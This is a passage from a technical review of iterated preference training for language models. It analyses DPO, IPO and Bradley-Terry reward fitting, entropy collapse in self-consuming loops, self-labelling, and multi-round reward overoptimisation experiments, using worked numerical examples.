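where w_t(i) is the win rate of response i against the round's samples. A share λ of those samples comes from the current policy, and the rest from a fixed source such as an older model. The loop thus has three settings: α for how closely the reference follows the policy, λ for how much of the data is on-policy, and η for how far each round moves.

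The effect of λ depends on which responses are compared. Take three responses with Bradley-Terry rewards of 2, 1 and −5. Against samples of the third alone, the first two both win more than 99.7% of the time, and their win rates differ by only 0.002. The difference rises to 0.23 when the samples come from the first two instead. A model that has stopped writing the bad response therefore learns to separate the good ones much more sharply. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases where a few good responses compete and a long tail of others loses to all of them. With only two responses, the difference in win rates is the same whatever mix of them is sampled, so λ has no effect.

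Chen and colleagues prove that if judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO has the same optimum for any sampling distribution that covers every response, and that this is true for no other kind of preference. The β/T identity therefore also holds for DPO under Bradley-Terry preferences. When real judges depart from the model, the policy DPO returns depends on the distribution the responses were sampled from, even with unlimited data.

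#### A condition for settling down

Let A be the table of win probabilities minus one half, and ‖A‖ its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Chen and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a single policy from any starting point if

α + ηλ‖A‖/2 < 1

The proof compares two copies of the loop that start from different policies. In each round, the mixed reference shrinks the difference between the policies to a fraction α of its previous size, and the difference in on-policy samples adds back at most a fraction ηλ‖A‖/2. If α + ηλ‖A‖/2 < 1, the two copies converge to the same policy. The result holds for any preferences, including inconsistent ones.

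The test is cautious, so a loop can fail it and still converge. With two answers, a 73% judge, a fixed reference, fully on-policy data and η = 10 (β = 0.1), the left side is 1.16, which fails the test, but the loop reaches its final policy in one round. The test can never be passed at α = 1, and it is hard to pass with many responses. In the worst case ‖A‖ is half the number of responses minus one, so with 1,000 responses and a fixed reference, ηλ would have to be below 0.004. The matching condition for DPO is even stricter because it divides by the square of the smallest sampling probability, and a language model gives most strings a probability close to zero. The test is more useful for showing which settings add stability (a smaller α, λ or η) than as a number to compute.

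#### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose three correct explanations of 17 × 24 differ in style, and judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability ½ + a. No Bradley-Terry model can represent these preferences, because A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A. Such preferences can arise if judges weigh brevity in one comparison and completeness in the next.

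A policy that writes all three equally often is a resting point. Disturb it slightly so that A becomes more common, and C, which beats A, now has the highest win rate. Training makes C more common, which favours B, which then favours A. Chen and colleagues show that these swings grow, and the policy never settles at the resting point, if

α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1

For a 73% preference (a = 0.23) and fully on-policy data, a loop with a fixed reference becomes unstable when β falls below about 0.13. At α = 0.9, the threshold is 0.31. When the reference is replaced every round, the loop is unstable at every β. DPO is four times as sensitive to small changes in win rates, which raises the 0.13 threshold to about 0.53. A loop at the common DPO setting of β = 0.1 would therefore be unstable even with a fixed reference.

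The proof covers only this symmetrical circle of three responses and policies close to the resting point. A language model chooses among far more than three responses, and most training runs stop after a few rounds, too few for a cycle to appear.

#### Preferences with a clear order

The other main result concerns what Chen and colleagues call strongly transitive preferences, where responses are ordered from best to worst and each response beats those far below it at least as reliably as it beats those just below it. Every Bradley-Terry model satisfies this. Chen and colleagues also assume that each response does strictly better than the next one down against at least one opponent, and that some samples come from a fixed source that covers every response.

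If the reference is replaced every round, the policy converges to the single best response, and from some round onwards its entropy, a measure of variety, falls every time. This is entropy collapse, and it extends the last row of the table of mixtures to a reward that moves. If α is below 1, every response keeps some probability. But Chen and colleagues give a lower bound on the share of the best response that approaches 100% as ηλ/(1 − α) grows:

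share of the best response ≥ 1 − 1/(exp(ηλδ/(2(1 − α))) − 1)

Here δ is 1 − λ times the smallest difference in win rate between neighbours in the order, measured on the fixed source. The factor 1/(1 − α) is the sum of the repeated additions from the previous part.

The bound contains λ(1 − λ), so it gives no information at λ = 1, the fully on-policy case that most loops use. The first λ in that product comes from a step in the proof and not from the update rule, so the formula is poor evidence that on-policy data cause collapse. The bound also omits the starting reference, π_0. Suppose there are two answers and π_0 gives the right one a probability of one in a million, with a judge that prefers the right answer 73% of the time, η = 50, λ = 0.5 and α = 0. Under the bound, the right answer should get a probability of at least 69%, but the update gives it 9%. The theorem therefore needs the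 assumption that the reference doesn't favour worse responses. The paper's proof and its DPO version both keep the reference term. For the same reason, the paper's claim that a more diverse reference can't prevent concentration is too strong. When α is below 1, the log-odds of π_0 count in full at the limit, and whether they matter depends on how much training adds to them.

#### Simulations on human ratings

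Chen and colleagues used Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset to see whether such behaviour arises outside constructed examples. The dataset contains 35,331 model responses that people scored separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 sets of four responses to the same prompt. For each pair in a set, they picked one of the five qualities at random and used the logistic function to convert the difference in scores into a win probability. They kept the 4,924 sets whose win probabilities were strongly transitive and the 118 that contained a cycle, and dropped the other 2,455.

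They then applied the update rule 3,000 times to each table, starting from equal probabilities. On the cyclic tables, the swings grew on average as α or ηλ increased, though some tables showed almost no swings. On the strongly transitive tables, the final entropy fell to nearly zero. The same patterns appeared when they estimated each win probability in two example tables from only five simulated comparisons. But when they varied λ separately, a larger on-policy share slightly raised the final entropy, contrary to what the bound suggests. Four responses may be too few to include the long tail that makes on-policy sampling sharpen differences.

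Each simulation run updates four probabilities by a formula and trains no language model, so the results show what the formula does with realistic inputs, not what gradient descent does to a network. The cycles in 118 of the 7,497 cases come from switching the quality being judged from pair to pair, so that fraction doesn't estimate how often people's preferences go in circles. The multi-round experiments described later provide evidence from trained models on replacing the reference.

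### Retraining on the outputs that people pick

A loop can concentrate in the same way without a KL penalty or preference loss. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses image generators whose users see K outputs, pick one by a Bradley-Terry rule extended to K options, and post it online. The next model is trained only to imitate the chosen outputs.

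When K is very large, one such generation multiplies each output's probability by exp(r) and normalises, which gives the KL-regularised optimum at β = 1 with the previous model as the reference. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that t generations match one round of RLHF with β = 1/t, which is the β/T identity again. A small K slows the process because no output can become more than K times as likely in one generation. In the running example, one generation raises the probability of "408" from 50% to 62% with K = 2 and to 68% with K = 4, and the result approaches 73% as K grows.

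They also prove that the average of exp(r) rises each generation by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The loop improves quickly while outputs differ in reward and stops when they all have the same reward. It leaves the original distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. If ten explanations of 17 × 24 tie for the top score, all ten remain in their original proportions. Chen and colleagues get a single output because their main theorem assumes there are no ties. The tie result assumes that each model fits its data exactly. With finite samples, a rare explanation can drop out by chance and can't return.

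Adding original data to each generation limits the concentration. If a share c of the training data consists of picked outputs and the rest comes from the original model, every output keeps at least 1 − c of its original probability. With c = 0.5 and a very large K, "408" settles at about 67% and could never exceed 75%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the reward still improves on the original, and that for c below 1/K the KL divergence from the original never exceeds log((1 − c)/(1 − cK)). A mixed reference does not guarantee a minimum probability for each output, because a large enough reward gap can overcome the reference's influence.

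### When concentration is a loss

Training should put nearly all the probability on "408" for the prompt "17 × 24", but the same amplification is harmful when it acts on a difference that nobody cares much about. Suppose two explanations are both correct and judges favour the shorter one 52% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.08. At β = 0.1, one round raises the probability of the shorter one from 50% to 69%. Five rounds raise it to 98% if the reference is replaced each time.

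Ferbach and colleagues show both kinds of concentration on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds they generated 50,000 images, used simulated choices to keep 2,500, and retrained the generator. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost nothing but aeroplanes, as that reward favours. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in its predicted class, whatever that class was. This reward doesn't explicitly favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes in the generator's output became steadily more uneven. Mixing in real images kept the classes roughly even while the average reward still rose.

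Real data helps less when the choices are corrupt. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports related CIFAR-10 experiments in which an attacker manipulated which images were kept, and a limited amount of real data did not undo the effect.

People may also disagree. Suppose 60% of judgements come from users who prefer short explanations and 40% from users who prefer detailed ones, and both groups favour their preferred style by a reward gap of 1. If developers fit one Bradley-Terry model to the pooled labels, short explanations win 54.6% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.19. With β = 1 and a reference replaced each round, short explanations make up more than 95% of the model's output by the sixteenth round and keep rising, so the preferences of the 40% have almost no effect on what the model writes.

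Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study a loop that keeps the two groups apart. Each selection uses one group's reward, drawn at random in proportion q to 1 − q, and the next model imitates the combined selections:

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · [q · exp(r_1(x))/Z_1 + (1 − q) · exp(r_2(x))/Z_2]

Z_1 and Z_2 are the current averages of exp(r_1) and exp(r_2). As detailed explanations become rare, Z_2 falls, and each remaining one gets a bigger boost whenever the second group chooses. In the example, the loop settles at 72% short and 28% detailed. As the gap between the groups' rewards widens, the split approaches 60/40. Falahati and colleagues prove that this limiting split matches a weighted Nash bargain. That is the compromise that maximises the product of the groups' gains, with each gain raised to the power of that group's share.

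This protection fails when the minority is too small. At a reward gap of 1, the formula predicts that any minority below 27% will disappear, because the majority's selections remove the minority's preferred outputs faster than the minority's selections can restore them. On CIFAR-10, Falahati and colleagues measured the entropy of the classes after retraining with two preferences, where ten equal classes would score 2.30. The entropy was 1.10 with an even split and 0.79 at 40/60, but only 0.04 at 30/70, about the same as with a single preference. They also retrained GPT-2 towards two target lengths, and its outputs stayed more varied in length when the targets were further apart.

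All these results assume that people's preferences are fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' preferences change in response to the model's outputs, and lists preference drift as a risk alongside loss of diversity. In such a loop, the reward might rise only because people have become used to the model's outputs.

Even when the policy concentrates on the right answer, the loop runs short of the wrong answers that training needs. After five rounds, "408" reaches a probability of 99.3%. At that level, a batch of 30 samples contains no wrong answer 82% of the time, so the prompt yields no preference pair. When a batch does contain a wrong answer, nine times out of ten it contains exactly one, and every pair from that prompt then has the same rejected response.

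## How Bradley-Terry models overfit comparisons the model generated itself

Once a policy writes "408" almost every time, the few comparisons a prompt still yields tend to have the same winner. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data has no finite solution. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this can stop the KL penalty from working. Their argument has three premises:

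1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite reward gap makes a win certain.
2. Maximum likelihood moves the predicted share of wins towards the observed share. If "408" won every comparison with "398", the observed share is 1, so a larger gap always fits the data better.
3. The best policy multiplies the reference odds by exp(gap/β). If the gap grows without limit, so do the odds of "408", and "398" ends with a probability of zero.

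The conclusion holds for any β. From a 50/50 reference, "408" reaches 99% at a gap of 0.46 if β is 0.1, at 4.6 if β is 1 and at 46 if β is 10. A larger β requires a larger gap, but the likelihood keeps increasing as the gap grows. DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, so its implicit reward has the same problem.

Bradley-Terry models overfit these comparisons because they use the logistic function to convert reward differences into win probabilities. Increasing the reward difference by one unit raises a win probability from 50% to 73%, but from 99% to only 99.6%. A gain of 0.6 percentage points near certainty therefore moves the policy as much as a gain of 23 points from an even chance.

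Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the argument on a policy that chooses among three responses. They compared each pair once. The first response beat both others, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the first response at every β they tried. They also report that DPO eliminates a response that never wins, which can only happen if the response has lost at least once. But the dataset they print for that test compares only the other two responses, so the DPO loss does not depend on the third.

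### How often small samples are unanimous

A small sample of labels is often unanimous, even though judges rarely agree every time. If each label independently favours the better response with probability p, all n labels agree with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.8 and three labels, that is 0.512 + 0.008, or 52%.

| True preference | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
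| 60% | 100% | 28% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 100% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 100% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

The first column matters most in practice, because *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a single comparison per prompt as the typical setting. With only one label, every pair is unanimous, and if the better response is truly preferred 80% of the time, one pair in five is unanimous for the worse response. Further rounds don't correct this by themselves, because a language model seldom writes the same long response twice, so a new round mostly adds new pairs with one label each.

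### The condition for finite estimates

In 1957, L. R. Ford gave the condition for a Bradley-Terry fit to have a finite solution. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, restate it in terms of sports teams. The estimates are finite if and only if the teams cannot be split into two groups such that one group won every game between them. Equivalently, if each game is drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser, it must be possible to follow the arrows from every team to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) calls this property strong connection.

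Butler and Whelan also work out what happens to each pair when the condition fails:

- If a chain of wins leads from A to B and another leads back, the fitted probability lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a chain leads only from A to B, the fitted probability that A wins is exactly 1.
- If no chain leads either way, the data leave the probability completely open.

In the earlier example of 1,001 comparisons, "408" beat "398" 731 times and lost 269 times, so that pair has a finite gap. But "418" won its only comparison, so by itself it forms a group that never lost to the rest.

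An automatic checker violates the condition on every prompt that has both right and wrong responses, because the right responses, taken as a group, win every comparison with the wrong ones. Extra samples don't help, because a deterministic checker always gives the same result, though they may help with human judges. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) says earlier work had shown that the condition probably holds if there are enough comparisons and the true strengths are not too far apart. One can verify the condition only after seeing the outcomes.

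If the checker is correct, an infinite gap is appropriate, since "408" should always beat "398". But the labels no longer represent the reward the developers wrote. At β = 1, the optimal policy for the reward in the running example answers "408" 73% of the time, while the optimal policy for DPO trained on the checker's comparisons answers it 100% of the time. For arithmetic, 100% is better. The problem is that the fit also rates responses that pass by luck infinitely far above the wrong ones.

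The checker also can't rank two right responses, because it produces no chain of wins between them. In theory their order is open, and in practice it can depend on accidents of training. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives an example that fits this case. Suppose a model has learned that explanation B beats a wrong answer 98% of the time. If it gives explanation A a 98.01% chance of beating the same wrong answer, it predicts that A and B are about equally likely to beat each other. If it gives A a 99.99% chance, the paper's formula predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time (the paper prints 96%). Two training runs that differ by about two percentage points on one pair can therefore differ by nearly 50 on another.

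### When the model labels its own pairs

In some loops, the current policy labels the new pairs with its own implicit reward. Let m be the implicit reward of response a minus that of response b, so the policy predicts that a wins with probability p = σ(m). The effect of training on these pairs depends on how the developers turn p into a label.

Suppose they draw the label at random from p. Each label pushes the margin by the outcome minus the prediction. With probability p, the label favours a and the push is 1 − p. With probability 1 − p, it favours b and the push is −p. The expected push is

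p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0

The model's own labels give it no new information, and on average they don't change its preference. But each label adds noise with variance p(1 − p), and the noise has a lasting effect. Suppose each round refits the margin exactly to three fresh labels. If the model initially gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, all three labels agree in the first round 52% of the time. The model's predicted probability then becomes 0 or 1, so it can never generate a dissenting label for that pair again. About 90% of such pairs reach this state within five rounds. Eventually they all do, with 80% favouring the response the model originally preferred and 20% favouring the other.

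Now suppose the label is always the model's top choice. If m is slightly above zero, every label favours a and every push is 1 − p, which is positive. The margin grows in every round. With small steps, it follows

m + exp(m) = (its starting value) + (sum of the step sizes)

so it eventually grows like the logarithm of the amount of training. A preference of only 52.5% rises to 90% after 1,000 steps of size 0.01, to 99% after 10,000 and to 99.9% after 100,000. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether a is the better response. If the model starts out slightly wrong, it becomes confidently wrong.

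The zero-gradient result also requires the labels and the loss to use the same reference policy. If the developers replace the reference with the current policy before training, the margin in the loss restarts at zero, but the labels still come from the old margin. The expected push is then p − ½. Fitting the labels exactly adds the old margin to the new reference, which doubles the log-ratio between the policy and the original model. The policy moves further in the direction it was already going, again without any outside evidence.

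These calculations don't apply directly to self-rewarding models, whose labels come from prompting the policy to grade each response. A grade can reflect knowledge that the implicit reward doesn't. But Yuan and colleagues' loop records only which of two responses scored higher, so a pair with average grades of 4.0 and 3.7 gets the same label as a pair with grades of 5 and 1.

### Targets that stay finite

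Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO to keep the KL penalty effective. IPO replaces the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit, with the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. The DPO margin divided by β, written h, is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's.

Each comparison enters the loss twice. As a win for the chosen response, it asks for h = 1/β. In reverse order, as a loss for the rejected one, it asks for h = 0. The average of the two squared errors is lowest halfway between, which gives

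L_IPO = average over pairs of (h − 1/(2β))²

The policy therefore aims for a fixed distance from the reference, and the loss rises again if it overshoots. If only a share q of the labels favours a response, the best h is 2q − 1 times the target. The table gives the optimum for "408" from a 50/50 reference:

| Labels for "408" | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
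| 80% | 80% | 57% | 99.9999% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% | 100% | 99.3% |

With IPO, accidental unanimity moves the policy by only a few points, and β again controls how far the policy can move. But IPO also limits justified changes. If the right answer starts at 1% and a wrong one at 99%, IPO at β = 0.1 raises the right answer to only 60%, however many times the checker confirms it. Replacing the reference each round removes that limit, since the next round allows another shift of 1/(2β) in log-odds, which would take the right answer past 99%. It also removes the protection against a wrong label that recurs.

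Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four responses and left language models to later work. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) later compared it with DPO in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, training Google's Gemma 7B on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with responses scored by GPT-4. On MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, the model scored 6.84 before preference training, 7.40 after DPO and 6.50 after IPO. The result comes from one model and one dataset, but it is evidence that preventing infinite gaps doesn't in itself produce a better model.

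Their own method uses soft labels. Instead of recording a win as 1, a soft label records it as a probability q below 1, and the loss becomes

− q · log σ(m) − (1 − q) · log σ(−m)

The loss is lowest at a finite margin, m = log(q/(1 − q)), which is 2.2 when q = 0.9. Kim, Seo and colleagues set q to σ(γ × score difference), where γ is a constant they tuned on validation data. The target margin is then γ times the difference in scores. If γ were 0.5, responses rated 8 and 6 would have a target margin of 1, and responses rated 8 and 7.8 would have a target margin of 0.1.

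On UltraFeedback, Gemma 7B scored 7.53 on MT-bench with soft labels and 7.40 with DPO. The difference was larger on a dataset of Reddit posts with votes as scores, where DPO lowered the score from 6.84 to 6.49 and soft labels raised it to 7.23. Kim, Seo and colleagues suggest that human votes are noisier, which fits the argument above, since treating labels as unanimous misrepresents noisy ones most. Both experiments trained on a fixed dataset, not in a loop. With a right-or-wrong checker, every pair of one right and one wrong answer has the same score difference, so the method gives them all the same target and can't treat a lucky guess differently from a sound solution.

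Hong and colleagues derive a finite target from a prior belief instead. Their reward model predicts a probability of winning and how certain that probability is, and the loss penalises moving away from a uniform prior. At full penalty weight, the best prediction after one observed win is 2/3, which is the classical Bayesian estimate after one success in one trial. The model takes example comparisons as input when it scores a pair, and the penalty weakens as the number of examples grows. With 16 examples, the optimum can rise to 17/18, or 94%. The theorem assumes that the predictions for each pair can vary freely, which is not true in a network.

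Hong and colleagues overstate the result when they say this guarantees that reward models don't over-optimise. A mistaken label moves the wrong response's preference probability to 2/3, just as a correct label does for the right response. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts from 50/50 would still end up giving that response 99.9% probability, much as it did with the 73% preference earlier.

### Iterative Data Smoothing

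The remedies above set a target for every pair in advance. Iterative Data Smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues proposed for their example with one stray comparison, lets the target depend on how often the data include the pair. Each pass over the data has two steps. First, the reward model takes a gradient step on the current labels. Then each label moves part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

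new label = (1 − s) · old label + s · predicted probability

where s is the label step. The speed at which a pair's reward gap changes is proportional to the number of times it appears. If the pair is common, the gap reaches the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. If it is rare, the gap has hardly moved from zero when the label reaches the prediction, which is still near ½. From then on the label no longer pushes the gap.

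For a single pair, one can calculate where this ends. Let ρ be the speed of the gap relative to the speed of the labels. Whenever the average label moves towards the prediction by some amount, the gap moves by ρ times that amount. Training stops when the two agree, so

gap = ρ · (observed share of wins − σ(gap))

Suppose ρ is 0.1 for a pair with one comparison, and hence 100 for a pair with 1,000. If "408" won 73.1% of 1,000 comparisons with "398", its fitted probability of beating "398" is 72%. If "418" won its only comparison with "408", its fitted probability of beating "408" is only 51%, whereas plain maximum likelihood would have given 100%. If a checker has labelled a pair 1,000 times with the same winner, that winner's fitted probability is 97%.

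Zhu and colleagues also prove a less favourable result, that the method's rewards stop changing only when they are all equal, so training would have to stop before the method forgets what it learned. But their equations use one shared label for all comparisons of a pair. The algorithm keeps a separate label for each comparison, and its rewards stop changing at any reward gap where the labels match the predictions, so the forgetting is probably a result of the simplified equations.

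They first tested the method on their worst-case example, extended to 10 and 20 responses, with 60 comparisons. With maximum likelihood, the loss on the true distribution began to rise during training, while with data smoothing it kept falling. They used only one random seed. Pessimistic estimation, an older remedy that subtracts a larger penalty from the rewards of rarely compared responses, also overfitted.

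For the larger test, Zhu and colleagues took the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues and relabelled them using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the ground truth. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the loss under data smoothing continued to fall. When they optimised a 125-million-parameter policy against the ordinary reward model, its true reward started to fall within a few thousand steps, but it kept rising when they used the smoothed one. For both methods, they used the reward model with the lowest validation loss, so overtraining alone does not explain the difference.

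The label step in these experiments was 0.7, so after two passes only 9% of the original label remained and the model was learning almost entirely from its own predictions. Training on predicted probabilities, rather than on labels sampled from them, gives zero expected gradient and adds no sampling noise. Smoothing thus works much like stopping early, with a different stopping time for each pair. The best checkpoint was also restored after each pass, because a bad set of updated labels could damage the model. Like other forms of self-labelling, data smoothing is weak against common errors, because the model learns a frequent mistake before the labels can soften.

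### Whether real reward gaps stay finite

The infinite-reward argument assumes training to the optimum, which nobody does, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues themselves acknowledge. They say that reward models in standard RLHF end up underfitted, and that this is why the KL penalty still works there. DPO loses this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model, though developers can still stop training early.

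Stopping early works partly because the model learns the correct ranking before it overfits. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one gradient step from equal rewards, each response's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, "408" has a net score of 461, "418" has 1 and "398" has −462. This ranking is already correct, because a single lucky win has very little effect compared with hundreds of comparisons. "418" overtakes "408" only after much more training.

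The gap also stays finite after any amount of training, and it grows slowly. Under unanimous labels it eventually grows with the logarithm of training time, so training for a hundred times as long adds about 4.6. But even a small gap can move the policy far from its reference. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1 raises the probability of "408" from 50% to 99.995%, so training would have to stop at a gap of a few tenths to keep the policy near the reference.

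The argument also assumes that each response has its own reward, which can change without affecting the others, but a network computes all rewards from the same weights. Suppose 1,000 pairs are so similar that the network gives them all the same reward gap, and the labels favour one kind of response in 800 of them. The best-fitting gap is then log 4, or about 1.39, even though each pair has only one label. The pairs act as repeated measurements of one preference, and the disagreement among them keeps the gap finite.

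This protection lasts only as long as the network can't distinguish the pairs. If it can rank every training pair correctly, doubling all its reward differences lowers the loss, so no finite rewards minimise it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* for one-token responses and a network in which only the last layer learns. Even though the pairs share that layer, if the model can fit the training set perfectly, gradient descent drives the loss to zero in the limit, which requires unbounded reward gaps.

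Their theorem also shows that a model with unbounded gaps can still generalise. An ordinary reward model's final layer computes the reward from the network's internal representation of the response. As the gaps grow, this layer converges to the direction that separates chosen from rejected responses by the widest margin. The model will then also rank new responses correctly if their representations fall on the right side. Infinite gaps disable β, but they don't determine whether the model has learned the distinction or memorised examples.

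The experimental evidence on full-size models is mixed. Zhu and colleagues' reward models got worse after one or two passes, as the argument predicts, but in Gao and colleagues' check, four passes made no difference to the gold score. These experiments didn't measure the size of the gaps, only losses and scores, which can worsen for other reasons. The argument reliably predicts which way the loss pushes a model, but not how far a particular run will get.

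### The implicit reward as a labeller

Self-labelling with the implicit reward could still help if the model generalises from old comparisons to new samples. Lin, Seto and colleagues tested this generalisation in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). They trained ordinary reward models and DPO policies on the same comparisons, starting from the same three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each picked the preferred response in new pairs.

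On new pairs from the training dataset, the implicit reward and the separate reward model were about equally accurate, with the separate model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The implicit reward also did worse when Lin and colleagues kept the prompts and changed only the model that wrote the responses, as happens in every round of iterated preference optimisation.

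They then ran the loop itself. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on UltraFeedback and continued for two rounds on new prompts, with labels from one reward or the other. The table gives the share of wins against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, corrected for response length:

| Labels from | Before | First DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
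| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Self-labelling gained 1.04 points over the two rounds, and labelling with the separate reward model gained 3.77. Neither loop received new human or GPT-4 judgements, and the separate reward model had learned from the same UltraFeedback comparisons as the policy, so its advantage came from generalising better. The small gain from self-labels is consistent with the zero-gradient result, which concerns labels drawn at random from the model's own probabilities for the same pairs. A model that is right more often than not on new prompts can gain from strengthening its top choices, at least for a while.

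Razin and colleagues argue against one proposed explanation for the difference, that a DPO policy has a harder task because it must write good responses as well as recognise them. They prove that an implicit reward can separate right from wrong responses by a margin δ even if the policy's probability of a right response rises by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β), so a probability that starts close to zero can stay there. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the policy wrote no valid routes.

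One proposed explanation is that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. A separate reward model scores a response using an internal representation of the whole text, and responses with similar meanings have similar representations. The implicit reward is instead a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens, the words or word fragments in which a model writes. The probabilities of all the tokens that could fill a given place sum to one, so if training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, "Sure" may become less likely, even though it means the same.

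In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained a separate reward model and an implicit reward to score agreement with a statement above disagreement. They wrote four responses of each type for training and paraphrased them for the test. Both rewards ranked the original responses perfectly. On the paraphrases, the separate reward model was right every time, while the implicit reward was right about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. Training on one way of agreeing had lowered the implicit reward for other ways of agreeing.

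On realistic data, the difference was smaller but in the same direction. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, then paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French and Spanish. The separate reward models were usually more accurate than the implicit reward on these altered responses. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code, the implicit reward did equally well or better. This qualifies Lin and colleagues' result, which came mostly from chat and summarisation datasets. In a training loop that keeps to one type of prompt, new wordings are probably more common than new subjects, and the separate reward model has the advantage on new wordings.

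Soft labels may narrow the gap. On RewardBench, which tests how well models rank responses, the implicit reward of Kim, Seo and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 75.6 after training with soft labels and 73.0 after ordinary DPO. The soft-label version scored higher on reasoning (75.0 versus 69.0) but lower on safety (71.1 versus 73.7).

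## What experiments over several rounds have found

Lin and colleagues ran their loop for two rounds after the first DPO training, too few to show whether a loop eventually damages the model. Retraining the reward model every round should help, since the new comparisons come from the policy that exploited the old reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, varying what each round carried over from earlier ones.

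### Four rounds with a simulated judge

They used a policy with 410 million parameters and, like Gao and colleagues, replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, here one with 7 billion parameters. Each round had four steps:

1. The current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The gold model picked the better response in each pair.
3. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, for five passes over the comparisons.
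4. They optimised the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so it was 0.02 for a policy at a KL divergence of 200 from its reference. The number of training steps therefore probably did more than the penalty to limit how far the policy moved. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds.

Every 300 steps, Wolf and colleagues scored the policy's responses to 2,000 new instructions with both the proxy and the gold model. In the best configuration, which pooled all the comparisons and restarted the policy each round, the gap between the two scores narrowed from round to round. The gold score at a given KL divergence also rose, but the gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth.

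An average can hide errors on the highest-scoring responses, which are the ones a policy learns to write, so the researchers also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. They rescaled each set of scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In every round, the discrepancy rose again as the policy moved far from its starting point, and it rose fastest in the first round.

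This measure can miss serious errors because it does not depend on which response got which score. Suppose a policy writes "408" and "398" equally often. If the gold model scores them 1 and −1 and the proxy scores them −1 and 1, the two score distributions are identical and the discrepancy is zero, although the proxy is wrong about both responses. The gap in average scores is safer evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

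### What to carry over in the reward

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Drawing an equal share from each round while keeping the total number of comparisons constant came second, slightly ahead of using only the newest comparisons.

By the fourth round, the pooled set held 4,000 comparisons, while the mixture and the newest-only set held 1,000 each. Most of the advantage of pooling may therefore come from having more labels, as Wolf and colleagues suggest. The small difference in results between the two equal-sized sets is a better estimate of how much older data help by differing from new data.

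The most informative comparison is between the first and fourth rounds when each used only its own 1,000 preference comparisons. Both policies started from the same initial model. The gold score fell below zero in the first round once the KL divergence passed about 200, but stayed positive in the fourth. Both rounds used the same judge and number of labels, so the difference is probably due to a later policy having written the fourth round's responses. Bai and colleagues' evidence that fresh data helps was weaker because their crowdworkers may have improved over time. The result rests on four seeds, half the usual number.

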